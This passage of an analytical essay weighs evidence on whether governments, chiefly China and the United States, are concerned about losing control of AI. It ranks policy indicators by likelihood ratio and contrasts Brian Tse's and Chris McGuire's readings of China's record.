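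China has no published total for safety spending, so a change in it would not show. Its next national budget is due in March 2027. Other governments may have raised their safety budgets by amounts too small to attract foreign attention. The 2027 budgets will be a fairer test than anything announced in the first few months, particularly if governments say how much of the new money is for AI systems that act without human direction.

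### Acts that cost more than money

Governments can show concern in other ways, some of which require far greater sacrifices than funding research. According to The Cognitive Revolution, Chinese regulators blocked the launch of completed chatbots for roughly six months in 2023 while officials wrote the standards. The government badly wanted a strong AI industry, but it let companies lose half a year in a new market.

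The rules that companies had to satisfy were mostly about content, so a government that feared politically sensitive answers but gave no thought to runaway AI would have been about as likely to impose the delay as one that feared both. Although the delay resembles the drastic act in the example, which had a likelihood ratio of 10, its ratio for loss of control is therefore close to 1, and a 30% estimate should stay near 30%.

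The delay is much better evidence that the Chinese government can slow its own companies when it wants to, which matters a great deal to anyone considering an agreement with it. It still has the means to do so, since a new AI service goes through a provincial review and then a national one, and companies deal with the regulator weekly or even daily. Because the Chinese government could impose a delay over loss of control more easily than most governments could, the absence of any known one is somewhat more telling.

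China's other recent measures also deal mainly with dangers other than loss of control. New rules ban AI companions for minors. A draft cybercrime law would require monitoring for the mass production of malicious code, which is a form of misuse. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) cites July reports by Reuters and the Financial Times that Beijing was considering limits on exports of its most advanced models. Such limits would cost Chinese companies a lot, since foreign customers provide a growing share of their revenue. Beijing could be considering them because it fears the spread of dangerous models, but a government that only wanted to keep its best technology from competitors would do the same.

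Once a company openly releases a model's weights, anyone can run the model, and no foreign government can take it back. Nathan Labenz found Chinese officials and researchers fairly relaxed about this, partly because they believed they could remove a model within China by putting pressure on cloud providers and tracing unregistered computers through their electricity use. If they are right, allowing open releases may show only that they think they could regain control at home, and isn't strong evidence that they think the models harmless.

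The United States has its own expensive AI policy in its controls on chip exports, which cost American companies sales. The controls are meant to keep China behind, and the government could have the same policy even if all its officials thought that AI would always stay under human control.

### Two readings of China's record

Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI in Beijing, argues that China is serious about AI safety. Chris McGuire, who led policy on China and AI at the White House under President Biden, thinks the Chinese government is largely unwilling to make or keep strong commitments. The two rely on almost entirely different evidence.

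The case that China takes the risk seriously relies heavily on figures collected by Tse's own organisation, Concordia AI. Its count of Chinese papers on frontier safety has grown more than tenfold since 2023. It also scores 47 leading models on capability and safety, including loss of control. Chinese models score worse than American ones on safety, but Labenz says much of the gap disappears if OpenAI and Anthropic are left out. He also cites political evidence, such as President Xi's speech in July and a study session at which Xi discussed technological loss of control with the Politburo, the party's top leadership.

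The Politburo study session may be better evidence than the July speech. In the 1980s, the CIA noticed that Soviet officials played down civil defence to Westerners while domestic publications kept stressing its importance, and it gave more weight to the publications. Xi delivered the July speech to an international audience that China was trying to impress. He had less need to impress the Politburo, though the party chooses which parts of such sessions to publicise.

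Some of Labenz's findings count against China. Chinese companies that signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul never published the risk frameworks they had promised. He suspects the companies see setting standards as the government's job.

McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, hardly uses safety figures. His main evidence is how China behaved when the two governments met to discuss AI risk in 2024. The Americans sent technical experts, and the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. He also points to China's long refusal to accept substantive arms control. The figures he gives are mostly about the AI race. He puts China eight months behind, says tighter controls could extend that to 18 or 24 months, and expects China to make only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms this year. He argues that a country that thinks it can catch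 up won't agree to limits that would stop it.

McGuire's evidence is strong on his main question, whether China would keep an agreement, but weaker on what Chinese officials believe. A government that feared losing control of AI, but feared falling behind the United States even more, would behave much as McGuire describes. One meeting is also a small sample. The governments agreed in May 2026 to start a new dialogue, but this neither proves nor disproves his case, because he expects China to use such talks to get technology.

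Tse's paper counts show that many Chinese researchers take the subject seriously, but a professor's choice of topic is a poor guide to what the state would give up. Both men also have something at stake, since Tse's organization, Concordia AI, promotes AI safety in China and cooperation with other countries, and McGuire wants tighter export controls.

Other observers suggest that beliefs differ within China. Graylin and colleagues spoke to people at the World AI Conference in July 2026 and heard that regulators still understood safety mainly as the control of information. They also heard that companies treated safety as a matter of compliance and that loss of control was largely absent from their priorities, though some safety institutions were paying it more attention. Foreign-policy scholars appear more worried. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, by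 aisafetychina, collects articles from around the time of the May summit. Scholars at Tsinghua and Fudan universities listed loss of control among the risks that the two countries should discuss. An essay from a leading foreign-policy think tank warned that it could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises, but neither the scholars nor the essay stated official policy.

The US treasury secretary said the talks aimed to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, which is also a worry about misuse. The talks could therefore succeed without showing that either government fears losing control of AI.

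Some future events would help show whether Tse or McGuire is right. If Tse is right, Chinese regulators might start requiring loss-of-control tests before approving a model, and technical experts might lead the Chinese side of the talks. McGuire would expect the diplomats to return with the same complaints about chips. Public research calls that named loss of control would also be useful evidence.

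### Which indicators tell the most

The table ranks the main indicators by how well each separates worried governments from unworried ones. The ratios are rough judgements for illustration, and the last column applies each to a starting estimate of 30%.

| Indicator | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Holding back the country's own leading models until they pass tests for loss of control | 10 | 81% |
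| Accepting foreign inspection of limits on its most capable systems | 5 | 68% |
| New money reserved for loss-of-control research | 3 | 56% |
| A legal duty on developers to test for loss of control | 2.5 | 52% |
| A rise in a safety institute's whole budget | 1.6 | 41% |
| A high share of government AI spending for safety | 1.4 | 38% |
| Having a safety institute | 1.3 | 36% |
| A leader's speech about loss of control | 1.2 | 34% |
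| Growth in the country's safety papers | 1.1 | 32% |
| Safety spending relative to private AI investment | 1 | 30% |

The acts at the top are expensive and hard to explain except by concern over loss of control. Accepting inspections ranks below holding back models because a government that was behind might accept inspectors just to slow down the leader. Money reserved for work on loss of control ranks above a general budget rise because it rules out the most likely alternative explanation, fear of misuse. A legal duty to test for loss of control is just as specific, but it is weaker evidence because companies pay most of the cost and a government may copy the wording from another country's law.

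An institute's existence should change the estimate less than a rise in its budget, because so many governments now have an institute. Safety's share of government AI spending should count slightly more than an institute's existence, since officials control both safety spending and total AI spending. Speeches are easy to make, though a leader's words can commit officials to act. Papers and private investment should count least because they depend mostly on people outside government.

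The order could change for a particular country. Papers deserve a little more weight in China, where the state pays most researchers. A budget rise deserves more weight if it follows an accident and officials cite the accident as the reason, and less if an election or a summit is near. An internal document that ranks risks, such as the one CAICT published in 2025, can be better evidence than any of the spending figures because it gives the officials' reasons.

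An observer who combines indicators also has to check that they are independent. Three independent signs with a likelihood ratio of 1.6 each would raise the estimate from 30% to 64%. But if one minister's decision to expand an institute led to a larger budget, more staff and, a year or two later, more papers, all three signs would reflect the same decision, and the estimate should rise only to about 41%.
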